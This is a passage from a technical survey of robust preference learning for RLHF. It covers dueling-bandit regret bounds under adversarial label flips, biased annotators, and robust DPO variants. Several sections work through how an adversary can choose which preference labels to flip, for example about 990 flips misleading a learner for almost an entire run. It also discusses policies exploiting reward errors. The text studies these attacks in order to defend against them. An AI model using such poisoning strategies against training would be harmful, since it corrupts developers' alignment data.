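SquareXPO's guarantee assumes that every label has the same chance of being bad, so it does not cover an adversary who chooses which labels to flip. Theorists have defences against such adversaries, but only for problems much simpler than training a language model. Most of this work assumes the adversary can flip at most $C$ labels over the whole run.

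### Finitely many options

The simplest model of learning from comparisons is the dueling bandit, which has no prompts. Each round, the learner picks two of $K$ options and sees which one wins. The probability that one option beats another is fixed but unknown, and a common assumption is that one option, the Condorcet winner, beats every other with probability above 1/2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the option with the highest reward. The gap $\Delta_k$ is the Condorcet winner's probability of beating option $k$, minus 1/2. Each round adds the average gap of the two chosen options to the regret.

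Agarwal and colleagues (2021) introduced a flip budget into this model. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, quote their bound, in which $C$ flips add regret of order $K^2C/\Delta_{\min}$, where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $\Delta_k$. Saha and Gaillard's own algorithm has expected regret of at most

$$\sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{4\log T + 12}{\Delta_k} + 2C,$$

plus a few smaller terms, where $k^*$ is the Condorcet winner. With ten options, every $\Delta_k$ equal to 0.1 and a million rounds, this is about $6{,}100 + 2C$. The corruption term in the older bound is about $1{,}000\,C$, ignoring constants. Neither algorithm needs to know $C$.

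The improvement comes from running two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. One copy picks the first option, the other picks the second, and each incurs a loss when its pick loses. Saha and Gaillard show that the dueling regret is the average of the two copies' regrets. Each copy's losses depend on the other's picks, which change as the other learns, so they follow no fixed distribution. Saha and Gaillard therefore chose an algorithm that tolerates arbitrary losses but still learns fast when the underlying preferences are stable. The same tolerance lets it withstand some false losses caused by flipped labels.

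With random flips at rates of 20% and 40%, the algorithm had the lowest regret of the five methods compared. This result gives little evidence of how it performs under a fixed budget of flips, because at a 20% flip rate $C$ is about $0.2T$, and $2C$ is close to the largest regret possible. The algorithm still succeeds because random flips shrink every $\Delta_k$ without changing the order of the options.

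If there is no limit on the adversary's flips, the learner has no stable preferences to recover. *Adversarial Dueling Bandits* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2020) studies a setting where the preference probabilities can change arbitrarily from round to round. It measures regret against the option with the best total Borda score, and proves that the best achievable regret is of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. For ten options and a million rounds that is about 21,500, whereas an ordinary bandit with arbitrary losses has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 3,200. The regret is higher because the learner may have to keep comparing options with ones it already knows to be poor in order to find out which has the best Borda score. The Borda scores are also computed from the changed preferences, so an adversary who makes a bad option win changes the target the learner is measured against.

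### Rewards that depend on features

Estimating each option separately is impractical when the options are texts. Di and colleagues instead assume that the reward is linear in $d$ known features, $r(x,a) = \theta^{*\top}\phi(x,a)$, so feedback on one response also informs the learner's estimates for responses with similar features. The feature vector $\phi$ has length at most 1, and the unknown vector $\theta^*$ has length at most $B$, so two rewards differ by at most $2B$.

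The link function must have a slope of at least $\kappa > 0$ over the range of possible reward differences. The sigmoid flattens as rewards move apart, so $\kappa$ is about 0.2 if rewards differ by at most 1, and about 1/150 if they can differ by up to 5.

The adversary is the strong one described earlier, which sees each pair before acting, and regret is twice the two-sided regret.

### Less weight for unfamiliar comparisons

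Di and colleagues call their algorithm Robust Contextual Dueling Bandits (RCDB). It estimates $\theta^*$ by maximum likelihood but gives some comparisons less weight than others. Let $z_i = \phi(x_i,a_i) - \phi(x_i,b_i)$ be the feature difference in round $i$, and let $\tilde y_i$ be the label after any flip. With the sigmoid as link function, the estimate $\theta_t$ minimises

$$\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2B^2} \;-\; \sum_{i<t} w_i \log \sigma\big(\tilde y_i\, z_i^\top \theta\big).$$

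This is the log loss used in DPO with a weight $w_i$ on each label and a small penalty on long vectors. The weights depend on how well earlier comparisons cover the direction $z_i$. A matrix keeps track of that coverage:

$$\Sigma_t = \frac{1}{B^2} I + \kappa \sum_{i<t} w_i\, z_i z_i^\top, \qquad u_t = \sqrt{z_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} z_t}.$$

The number $u_t$ is the uncertainty of the new comparison. It is large if the learner has rarely compared responses that differ in this way, and it falls roughly as one over the square root of the total weight of similar comparisons. The weight is

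$$w_t = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{\tau}{u_t}\right\}, \qquad \tau = \frac{\sqrt d}{C\sqrt\kappa}.$$

Suppose there are five features, rewards differ by at most 1 and the adversary has 100 flips. Then $B$ is 0.5, $\kappa$ is 0.2 and $\tau$ is 0.05. The first comparison along a new direction, with a feature difference of length 1, has an uncertainty of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1. If the learner compares only along that direction, labels reach full weight after about 3,600 comparisons.

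The weight depends only on the pair, not on the label, so RCDB does not try to detect flips. It discounts correct and flipped labels equally on unfamiliar comparisons, where a single label would otherwise move the estimate furthest.

The learner then chooses the pair $(a,b)$ that maximises

$$\big(\phi(x_t,a) + \phi(x_t,b)\big)^\top \theta_t \;+\; \gamma\, \sqrt{\big(\phi(x_t,a)-\phi(x_t,b)\big)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} \big(\phi(x_t,a)-\phi(x_t,b)\big)}.$$

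The first term is the combined estimated reward of both responses. The second is an exploration bonus for comparing responses whose difference is still uncertain, scaled by $\gamma$, which comes from the analysis below. As uncertainty falls, both choices move towards the best response. RCDB therefore avoids a weakness of XPO, which always takes the second response from a fixed and possibly poor reference policy. Its drawback is that it must search over all pairs, which is easy for 32 options but infeasible for all possible texts.

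### Why flips do not widen the confidence region

An optimistic learner needs a confidence region, a set around $\theta_t$ that contains $\theta^*$ with high probability. Di and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every round satisfies

$$\sqrt{(\theta_t-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma_t\, (\theta_t-\theta^*)} \;\le\; \gamma = 1 + \tau C + \sqrt{\frac{d}{\kappa}\log\frac{1+2TB^2}{\delta}}.$$

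The proof separates the error in $\theta_t$ into three parts. The penalty on long vectors contributes at most 1. The ordinary randomness of clean labels contributes the square root, by a standard concentration inequality. The flips contribute the middle term. One flipped label in round $i$ shifts the estimate by at most $w_i u_i$ in this measure, and the weight formula keeps that product at or below $\tau$. Later comparisons can only reduce the shift, because they add to $\Sigma_t$. All the flips together therefore contribute at most

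$$\tau C = \sqrt{d/\kappa}.$$

The budget has cancelled out, and what remains is no larger than the contribution of ordinary randomness.

In the example with 100 flips, the flips add at most 5 to the radius. Over 10,000 rounds with $\delta = 0.05$, ordinary randomness contributes 17, so the radius rises from 18 to 23. Without weights, an adversary who reversed the first 100 labels along one direction could shift the estimate by about 20. In general, the unweighted shift can grow as $\sqrt{C/\kappa}$.

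### The regret and the matching lower bound

The rule for choosing pairs limits the regret in each round to $2\gamma u_t$. The chosen pair scores at least as high as a pair made of the best response and either chosen one, so the reward the learner gives up cannot exceed twice the bonus. Summing over rounds gives two terms:

- In rounds with full weight, the squared uncertainties add up to at most order $d/\kappa$, apart from logarithms. The sum of $\gamma u_t$ is then at most of order $\gamma\sqrt{dT/\kappa}$, which is $d\sqrt T/\kappa$.
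- In rounds with reduced weight, $u_t = w_t u_t^2/\tau$. The weighted squares also add up to order $d/\kappa$, and $\gamma/\tau$ is of order $C$, so these rounds contribute $dC/\kappa$.

The total regret is therefore of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T + dC}{\kappa},$$

up to logarithms. Since the adversary's contribution does not grow with $T$, its share of the average regret per round shrinks to zero in a long run. The two terms are equal when $C = \sqrt T$. In a million rounds, up to 1,000 flips therefore at most double the order of the bound.

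Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate for every link function. The $d\sqrt T$ term is the usual statistical limit. For the $dC$ term, they consider $d$ options with unrelated features. One option has a reward of 1/4 and wins 75% of its comparisons, and the rest have a reward of 0. The adversary replaces the label with a coin toss the first $C$ times the learner compares the better option.

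With ten options and $C = 100$, the learner makes 500 choices in the first 250 rounds, two per round. At most five options can appear 100 times or more, so at least five appear fewer than 100 times, and the learner has no evidence about them. If the best option is one of these, at least 150 of the rounds have shown two inferior options, and each of those rounds adds 0.5 to the regret. In general, the learner needs a number of rounds proportional to $dC$ to exhaust the adversary's budget on every option that might be best.

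The factor $1/\kappa$ comes from rescaling. If the link function is $\kappa$ times as steep and all rewards are $1/\kappa$ times as large, the labels are unchanged but every mistake loses $1/\kappa$ times as much reward.

This lower bound seems to contradict the $2C$ in Saha and Gaillard's result, since the example has only finitely many options. The two results differ because Saha and Gaillard count changes to the outcome of every comparison with the best option, including comparisons the learner does not make. Making the best of ten options look average takes at least 2.25 such changes per round, so 100 changes last about 44 rounds. An adversary who sees the pair only needs to act when it includes the best option, and then flipping a third of that option's wins is enough. If the learner chooses pairs evenly, 100 flips last about 2,000 rounds.

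### A version for the sigmoid

For the sigmoid, $1/\kappa$ grows as $e^{2B}$, so RCDB's bound is exponential in the reward range. Much of this dependence is unnecessary, because once the learner mostly compares good responses with each other, their rewards are close and the sigmoid's slope is near 1/4 rather than $\kappa$.

Di and colleagues exploit this in a second algorithm, RCDB-S. For each comparison it calculates the largest reward difference consistent with the current confidence region, takes the slope of the sigmoid at that difference, and uses this slope in place of $\kappa$ in a second coverage matrix. That matrix determines the exploration bonus. The regret is of order

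$$d B^{1.5}\sqrt T \;+\; \frac{dBC}{\kappa} \;+\; d^2B^2\left(\frac{1}{\kappa^2} + \frac{B}{\kappa}\right),$$

again up to logarithms. The leading term in $T$ no longer contains $\kappa$.

The last term does not grow with $T$, but it is large. It accounts for the early rounds, when the learner still compares good responses with bad ones. With five features and rewards that differ by up to 5, it is about 3.6 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is better than the old one when there are no flips only after about 24 million rounds.

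The corruption term still has the factor $1/\kappa$ and is now also multiplied by $B$. A strong adversary can wait for lopsided comparisons, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. It is unclear whether any algorithm could avoid this, because the matching lower bound uses a linear link function and does not apply to the sigmoid.

### When the number of flips is unknown

RCDB needs the number of flips, $C$, to set its weights, but an adversary is unlikely to disclose it. Di and colleagues therefore replace $C$ with a guess, $\bar C$. If the true number of flips is at most $\bar C$, regret is of order $(d\sqrt T + d\bar C)/\kappa$. If the true number exceeds $\bar C$, the only guarantee is the trivial bound, which is proportional to $T$.

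A guess of $\bar C = \sqrt T$ does not increase the order of the regret bound, because the regret on clean data is already $d\sqrt T/\kappa$. A higher guess protects against more flips but raises the bound even if no flips occur. Di and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by He and colleagues that this trade-off is unavoidable against a strong adversary. An algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data cannot keep its regret sublinear once $C$ is of order $\sqrt T$ or more.

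A small number of flips can cause large regret because an efficient learner soon stops testing options that look inferior. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, a reward difference of 0.41, and an algorithm's regret over a million clean rounds is 2,000. Each comparison of A with B adds 0.41 to the regret, so the algorithm makes at most about 4,900 of them. Now suppose B is the better response and wins 60% of the time. An adversary who reverses a third of B's wins makes B appear to win only 40%. This takes about 990 flips, because the learner makes so few of these comparisons. The data look the same as in the first case, so the learner settles on A and shows it as both responses in nearly every round. The regret is about 800,000, although only 0.1% of the labels were flipped.

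An algorithm can be made robust to these flips only by testing B more often, which raises its regret when the labels are clean. This trade-off disappears if the adversary has to commit before seeing the pair. Di and colleagues note that, in that case, a general method from 2022 converts algorithms that need $C$ as an input into ones that do not.

Underestimating $C$ slightly may do less harm than the guarantee implies, because the estimate deteriorates gradually even though the proof fails as soon as the confidence region's radius is too small. In the earlier example with $\bar C = 100$, a true count of 200 would raise the required radius from 23 to 28.

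### Simulations of RCDB

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on synthetic problems with five features, 32 options and the sigmoid as link function. Each run lasted 2,000 rounds, and they averaged the regret over ten runs. The adversary could flip 45 labels, about $\sqrt T$ or 2% of the total. They simulated four adversaries:

- one that flipped the first 45 labels;
- one that flipped labels at random until the budget ran out;
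- one that flipped only labels in favour of the better option;
- one that made a particular poor option win its comparisons.

RCDB had lower regret than three existing algorithms in all four cases. The most informative comparison is with MaxPairUCB, which chooses pairs by the same rule and differs mainly in giving every label full weight. Di and colleagues tuned the competing algorithms separately for each adversary but set RCDB's parameter from $C$ alone. However, they gave RCDB the true value of $C$. In a further test with budgets from 20 to 200 flips, RCDB's regret grew roughly linearly in $C$, as expected from the theory.

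The regret bound is uninformative at this scale. Rewards in these problems can differ by up to 4, which makes $1/\kappa$ about 57 and $d\sqrt T/\kappa$ about 12,700, while choosing pairs at random would give an expected regret of at most 8,000. RCDB's success in the simulations therefore shows that the weights can help well before the bound becomes informative. The simulations did not test rewards that are nonlinear in the features.

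### Labellers who improve with practice

An adversary who reverses the most damaging labels is a pessimistic model of an ordinary person. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, study people who misjudge their own preferences at first and improve as they see more options. The error affects the perceived reward difference and not the label directly:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b) + e_t\big), \qquad |e_t| \le E\, t^{\rho-1}.$$

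The constant $E$ sets the initial size of the errors, and $\rho$, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly they fade. With $E = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000. The errors may be as harmful as possible within these limits. Their total is of order $T^\rho$, which plays the role of $C$.

A reward error of 0.01 changes a preference by at most a quarter of a percentage point, so this looks much easier than facing outright flips. Cheng and colleagues nevertheless prove that regret must be of order

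$$d\,\max\{\sqrt T,\; T^\rho\},$$

even if the learner knows $\rho$. This is the same dependence on total corruption as in RCDB's bound. They treat it as a hint that fading errors are no easier, because their options form a continuous space and the reward is a strongly concave function, one with a single rounded peak.

A one-dimensional example shows how small errors do so much harm. The options are numbers $a$ between -0.1 and 0.1, with reward $\theta a - a^2/2$, where $\theta$ is either 0.1 or -0.1. The best option is at one end of the range, depending on $\theta$. An error of at most 0.02 in each perceived reward difference cancels the part that depends on $\theta$, so the labels are the same in both cases. Any learner therefore loses an average of at least 0.005 per response in at least one case. Such small errors matter because the reward differences between nearby options are also small.

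Cheng and colleagues also give an algorithm, RoSMID, which achieves this rate up to logarithmic factors. It compares the current option with a nearby one in a random direction, uses the label to estimate the slope of the reward, and takes a step uphill. The steps are smaller when $\rho$ is above 1/2, so no single misjudgement moves the learner far. In simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than $T^\rho$ for the tested values of $\rho$ between 0.5 and 1.

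If the learner does not know $\rho$ and the errors need not fade, the step size creates a trade-off like the one for RCDB. With the usual step size, RoSMID has regret of order $\sqrt T$ on clean data, and sublinear regret if the total error grows more slowly than $T^{3/4}$. Smaller steps can raise this limit to nearly $T^{0.9}$, but then regret on some clean problems is at least of order $T^{0.8}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{0.8}$ is about 63,000, while $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

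The tolerance of $T^{3/4}$ exceeds the $\sqrt T$ barrier for unknown flips because the problems differ. In the example with A and B, the learner stops comparing the two, so the adversary can stop flipping labels. With a smooth objective, the learner keeps comparing neighbouring options, and each comparison gives a little information about which direction is better. To hide the best option, the adversary has to interfere with almost every comparison.

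### A budget for each response

In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues study reinforcement learning over sequences of actions and apply the adversary's budget to each response separately. The learner compares each new sequence with a fixed reference $m$ times and converts the average win rate into a reward estimate. An adversary may alter up to $C$ of those $m$ labels. The defence moves the average win rate a fraction $C/(C+m)$ of the way towards 1, so that the learner does not abandon a sequence that false labels have made look bad.

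Yang and colleagues prove that the learner then finds a policy within a chosen distance of the best one, with high probability, if

$$m = \max\left\{ \frac{256\, d \log(4d/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\kappa^2},\; \frac{32\, C\sqrt d}{\epsilon\,\kappa} \right\}.$$

Here $d$ is the eluder dimension of the reward class, $\epsilon$ is the required accuracy of the reward estimates, and $\kappa$ is again the smallest slope of the link function. This bounds the number of comparisons, not the regret. The learner needs to know $C$ but not the adversary's strategy.

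The second expression means that the adversary can alter at most a share $\epsilon\kappa/(32\sqrt d)$ of the labels for any sequence, which is a severe restriction. In the paper's simulation, an agent moves on an 11-by-11 grid with five possible actions, so $d$ is 605. The agent took the best action 97.72% of the time, both when the defended method was under attack and when the original method was not. But the stated settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each combination of position and action, and the adversary alters only 1.4 million of them, or about one in 5.7 million. Such a small share could hardly have changed the result even without a defence.

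### Comparing a flip budget with contamination

To compare these results with contamination, let the budget grow with the run, so that $C = \alpha T$. RCDB's regret is then of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T + d\,\alpha\, T}{\kappa},$$

and the average regret per round levels off at order $d\alpha/\kappa$.

The unavoidable term for contamination in a bandit, $\alpha T$, lacks the factor $d$. In the earlier example with ten options, a million rounds and $\alpha = 0.01$, it was about 10,000. The corresponding term for a strong adversary is about 100,000, ignoring constants and $\kappa$. It is larger because the adversary saves its flips for the few comparisons that would reveal the best option, while contamination affects every comparison at the same rate.

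The difference is far greater for a learner that does not expect an attack. In the example with A and B, about 990 well-chosen flips in a million labels led the learner to the wrong response for almost the entire run. Contamination at the same rate of 0.1% would lower the observed 60% preference to 59.9% at worst.

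## Feedback that is systematically wrong

An annotator pool or AI judge that favours long answers makes the same kind of mistake whenever the longer answer is worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a similar bias towards answers that are fluent but wrong. Like contamination, such a bias leaves an error that more data can't remove. Adding labellers doesn't help if they share the bias.

### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

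Suppose the shorter of two answers is better, and unbiased labellers would prefer it 60% of the time. A shared bias towards longer answers lowers this to 45%. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the worse answer under this bias and under random flips at $p = 0.3$, which lower the 60% to 54%.

| Labellers | Random flips | Shared length bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 55% |
| 101 | 21% | 84% |
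| 1,001 | 0.6% | 99.9% |

With 11 biased labellers, chance moves the observed share by about 15 percentage points, as much as the bias does. Adding labellers reduces the effect of chance but not the bias.

Averaging removes the part of the bias that differs between people, but not the part they share. Suppose individual biases vary around zero with a standard deviation of 15 points, and any two labellers' biases have a correlation of 0.2. The average of a very large pool would still have a typical bias of 6.7 points. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can produce such correlations, so the bias of distressed raters could remain after averaging. The argument is analytical and uses illustrative parameter values.

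Training can amplify a small bias. If 55% of labels favour the longer of two equally good answers, the fitted reward difference is 0.20. At $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that was equally likely to give either answer before training gives the longer one 88% of the time afterwards. Biased labels may also fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with a reward equal to the true one plus a bonus for length, so a good fit does not rule out bias.

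### Many imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures bias by how far it moves preference probabilities. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner and a fixed reference policy each produce a sequence of actions, such as the tokens of a response. Then $M$ sources, which may be people or models, each return a label comparing the two sequences.

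An ideal labeller would prefer the learner's sequence with probability $p_k^*$, while source $m$ prefers it with probability $p_k^m$. A deviation budget $\omega$ limits the total difference for each source:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |p_k^m - p_k^*| \le \omega.$$

A bias of 10 percentage points uses 0.1 of the budget per episode, so a budget of 25 covers 250 such episodes. The biases may depend on earlier episodes and may be the same for all sources. Regret is the total shortfall in the learner's probability of beating the reference policy, as the ideal labeller would judge it.

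Shi and colleagues prove that, up to logarithms, every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order

$$\max\left\{\sqrt{K/M},\; \omega\right\}.$$

The first term is the statistical limit without bias. Each episode yields $M$ independent labels, which shrinks the random error by a factor of $\sqrt M$.

The second term comes from a two-world argument like the one for contamination. Suppose there are two actions and $\omega$ is at most $K/4$. One action beats the reference policy with probability $\tfrac12 + \omega/K$ and the other with probability $\tfrac12$, but every source answers at random. These answers stay within the budget and hide which action is better, so the regret is at least $\omega/2$ in one of the two cases. With $K$ = 10,000 and $\omega$ = 1,000, this lower bound is 500 for any number of sources.

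Their algorithm, RL-MSIP, repeats four steps:

1. It fits a reward to the labels of all sources by weighted least squares. A pair gets less weight if rewards that fit the earlier data still disagree about it.
2. If the effects of actions are unknown, it estimates them with similar weights. Biased labels do not corrupt these observations directly, but they influence which actions the learner tries.
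3. It picks the policy with the highest optimistic win rate against the reference policy, which is the estimated win rate plus bonuses for uncertainty.
4. After collecting new labels, it keeps a random sample of past data, favouring the most informative observations and reweighting them to make up for those it drops.

The weights in the first step serve the same purpose as those in RCDB, the algorithm for adversarial flips. Shi and colleagues state that an optimistic learner without such weights can have regret of order $\omega\sqrt K$, even if it averages many sources. They rely on earlier work on corrupted bandits for the decisive step of the proof.

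If the effects of actions are known and the reward is linear in $d$ features, RL-MSIP has regret of order

$$d\sqrt{K/M} + d\,\omega,$$

up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound in $K$, $M$ and $\omega$, but not in $d$. The effects are known when a language model writes a single response, because each token is simply appended to the text. In a task where they are unknown, such as a conversation with a user, the bound gains a term of order $\sqrt K$ that does not shrink with $M$. Extra labels on the same sequence give no extra observations of how the environment responds.

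### When another source stops helping

$\sqrt{K/M}$ and $\omega$ are equal when $M = K/\omega^2$. With more sources than that, the bias term is larger. The table gives their sum for 10,000 episodes, ignoring $d$, constants and logarithms.

| Sources | $\omega = 0$ | $\omega = 25$ | $\omega = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 125 | 200 |
| 4 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| 16 | 25 | 50 | 125 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 110 |
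| Unlimited | 0 | 25 | 100 |

A budget of 100 is an average bias of one percentage point per label. Even with a bias this small, unlimited extra sources could at most halve the sum. If the average bias stays at $b$ throughout the run, then $\omega = bK$ and the useful number of sources is about $1/(b^2K)$, which falls as the run gets longer. In this case, regret grows in proportion to $K$ for any method. The result is therefore most useful for biases that fade or seldom matter. It is less useful for a permanent preference for long answers, which does not fade and often matters.

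These figures are for the worst case, in which all sources share a bias. The proof uses the average label, so opposite biases can cancel. If half the sources favour long answers by 10 points and half favour short ones by 10 points, the average is unbiased. Averaging ten copies of the same judge does not reduce bias, because they all have the same one.

Knowing where the bias occurs can also help. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) studies feedback that is biased on a fixed subset of contexts, and finds that a method for identifying those contexts is enough to recover the correct preference direction. That method still has to be developed using evidence other than the biased labels.

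Like RCDB, RL-MSIP needs an upper limit on the budget and has only a trivial guarantee if the true budget exceeds it. With $K$ episodes and $M$ sources, a limit of $\sqrt{K/M}$ does not raise the order of the regret bound, but this limit shrinks as the number of sources grows. Over 10,000 episodes, it is 100 with one source but only 10 with a hundred.

### Training against the worst plausible judge

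Another approach is to assume that the judge is wrong by a limited amount on every comparison and prepare for the worst case. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) consider all judges whose preference probabilities differ from the actual judge's by at most $\rho$ on each pair. They minimise the largest loss that any judge in this set could produce. They build on SAIL, a 2024 form of online DPO whose loss accounts for the policy generating its own comparisons.

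The worst case has an exact formula. In the notation used here, where $h_\pi$ is the reward difference that the policy implies, it is

$$L_{\text{robust}}(\pi) = L(\pi) + \rho\; \mathbb{E}_{a,b \sim \pi}\,\big|h_\pi(x,a,b)\big|,$$

where $L(\pi)$ is the ordinary loss under the actual judge. To see why, let $q$ be the probability that a judge prefers $a$. The expected loss on the pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(h) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-h),$$

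which is a straight line in $q$ with slope $-h$. Its maximum over an interval of half-width $\rho$ is therefore at one end, $\rho|h|$ above the value in the middle. The judges in the set can err differently on each pair, so these increases average to the penalty. The formula requires only that the whole interval lies between 0 and 1.

If the pairs are fixed and the policy can fit each one separately, the penalty moves every fitted preference towards 50% by $\rho$, stopping at 50%. With $\rho = 0.1$, a 90% preference becomes 80%, and a 58% preference becomes 50%. This is cautious, but it does not correct the bias. If a bias towards longer answers produces a 65% preference between two equally good answers, the penalty reduces it to 55%, just as it does a genuine 65% preference.

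Optimisation is more complicated online because the response pairs are not fixed. The penalty is zero at the reference policy, but it also approaches zero if the policy almost always gives the same response, because the two sampled responses are then almost always identical. The penalty can therefore rise and then fall as the policy moves away from the reference, so the objective is not convex.

Li and colleagues guarantee that training gets close to a stationary point, meaning a policy that small changes would barely improve. For a finite set of responses and log-linear policies, on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels bring the expected squared gradient of a smoothed objective below $\varepsilon$. The resulting policy may still be far from the best one, and the guarantee does not bound regret, the reward lost during training.

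Their experiment uses 12 candidate responses per prompt and a policy with seven parameters. The training judge favours a style feature, meant to resemble redundancy, but only where it conflicts with the true reward. This bias moves a preference by at most 7.5 percentage points in the main test. Li and colleagues then score the trained policies with judges ranging from 0 (the ideal judge) to 1 (the worst judge within 7.5 points of the training judge). The table gives the loss at both ends, averaged over ten runs. The last column is the average size of $h_\pi/\beta$, which is zero for the reference policy.

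| Training | Ideal judge | Worst judge | Average $\lvert h_\pi\rvert/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary with extra KL penalty | 0.6930 | 0.6933 | 0.0385 |

The robust version is slightly worse under the ideal judge but better once the scoring judge is past about 0.23 on the scale, where the judge differs from the ideal one by at most about 3.4 percentage points on any pair. When Li and colleagues changed the limit on the bias, this threshold moved to 0.42 for a limit of 5 points and 0.09 for a limit of 10.

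The robust policy seems to win mainly because it learns very little. The reference policy would have a loss of $\log 2$ (0.6931) under every judge, and the robust policy is almost indistinguishable from it by these measures. The extra KL penalty gives nearly the same result. If the ideal judge defines the true preference, only the score at 0 measures real success, and ordinary training did better there despite its biased labels. The scores on the rest of the scale show how well each method protects a developer who does not know which judge is ideal.

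The loss that comes with that protection depends on $\rho$, which is also unknown in practice. Validation under high distortion selected the full radius of 7.5 points. A rule that allowed a loss of at most 0.001 in true reward selected only 2.5% of that radius.

### Corruption, over-optimisation and length together

Biased labels are especially harmful when the policy exploits errors in the estimated reward, a problem called over-optimisation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, address both problems, together with excessive length, in a method called DPO-COV. The online version chooses its pairs as XPO does and makes three changes to the DPO loss:

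- An unknown error $\xi_t$ in each label's reward difference accounts for corruption. The method estimates these errors and penalises their total size.
- An exploration bonus like XPO's counters over-optimisation, because it brings in new labels that can correct the estimated reward.
- A length penalty subtracts $\nu$ from the reward for every token.

Solving for the best error estimates $\xi_t$ caps each label's weight in the DPO update at a preset number $\lambda$. The experiments use $\lambda = 0.7$, so the cap applies when the rejected response's reward under the policy exceeds the chosen response's by more than 0.85.

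Write $\Xi = \sum_t |\xi_t^*|$ for the total size of the true errors. After $T$ rounds, the method returns a random policy from the run. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected gap is at most of order

$$(3+e^{R_{\max}})\,\log T\,\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\,\big(\log(NT/\delta) + \Xi\big)}{T}},$$

where $N$ is the effective number of candidate rewards and $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the coverability of the policy class. If $\Xi$ grows no faster than $\log T$, the gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms. If every label has an error of size $b$, then $\Xi = bT$ and the bound never falls below order $\sqrt b$. Like the result of Shi and colleagues, it offers little against a permanent bias.

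The theorem also does not show that the error estimates help. It requires $\lambda \ge \sigma(R_{\max})$, and no policy in the class can disagree with a label strongly enough to reach that cap. All the estimated errors are then zero, so the guarantee applies equally to the method without them. The theorem shows that optimistic DPO tolerates a limited total error, but any evidence that the cap helps has to come from experiments.

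Length enters the guarantee differently, because the gap refers to an objective that already includes the length penalty $\nu$, which the designer chooses. If biased labels add a bonus $w$ per token to the learned reward, setting $\nu = w$ cancels it exactly, but the designer cannot tell from the labels how much of the apparent value of length is bias. In the experiments $\nu$ was 0.0005 and $\beta$ was 0.05, so the penalty on an extra 200 tokens reduced a response's odds by a factor of about 7.4.

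Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three online rounds, using labels from a preference model with no added corruption. Its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.87% with all three changes and 6.58% with plain online DPO. The cap alone gave 7.03%, but the exploration bonus and the length penalty each did worse on its own than plain DPO. In a separate offline test, the length penalty alone shortened the average answer only from 709 to 706, which is little evidence that it controls verbosity.

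### Which preference counts as true

All three approaches assume that a true preference exists apart from the labels. Shi and colleagues attribute it to an ideal labeller with a single reward function. Li and colleagues assume only that the ideal judge is within $\rho$ of the actual judge on every pair. Chen and colleagues treat it as a Bradley-Terry reward that remains after removing the label errors, and they then add the designer's length penalty to the training objective.

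When people genuinely disagree, we cannot tell from the labels what the true preference is. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes, one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. Suppose half the labellers prefer a short answer 80% of the time and the other half prefer it 20% of the time. If the ideal labeller represents the average person, the true preference is 50%, and every labeller is 30 points off. If it represents the first group, that group makes no errors and the second is 60 points off. The labels are the same in both cases, but the budget $\omega$, the radius $\rho$ and the errors $\xi_t$ depend on whom the ideal labeller represents. Shi and colleagues leave such differences to future work.

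Even after a developer has chosen whose preference counts, the size of the bias is hard to measure. If two sources differ by 20 points on a pair, at least one of them is at least 10 points from the truth. But even perfect agreement between sources does not put an upper limit on the bias, because they may share the same bias. Li and colleagues suggest annotator disagreement as one guide for setting $\rho$, but disagreement would not reveal a preference for long answers that all the annotators share.

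## Noise in real preference data and results from experiments

The value of these defences depends on how many real labels are wrong. Papers on noisy preferences commonly put the share at 20 to 40%. If those errors were random flips, training would need 2.8 times as many labels at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. So it matters where real data fall in this range, and whether the range measures errors at all.

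### Where the 20 to 40% range comes from

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ROPO* that many studies have observed noise at this level, from both people and language models. One paper they cite, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), tabulates "noise rates" from earlier papers. The rates are 19 to 37% for people, 15% to about 41% for AI judges and 21 to 37% for reward models.

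The range for people comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which 58 people compared chatbots' answers to the questions in MT-Bench, a small benchmark. Gao and colleagues describe them as crowd workers, but they were mostly graduate students, and the study treats them as experts. On the first question of each conversation, two labellers agreed 81% of the time when both named a winner, and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third verdict. Subtracting these rates from 100% gives 19% and 37%, so the range measures disagreement between labellers, not error.

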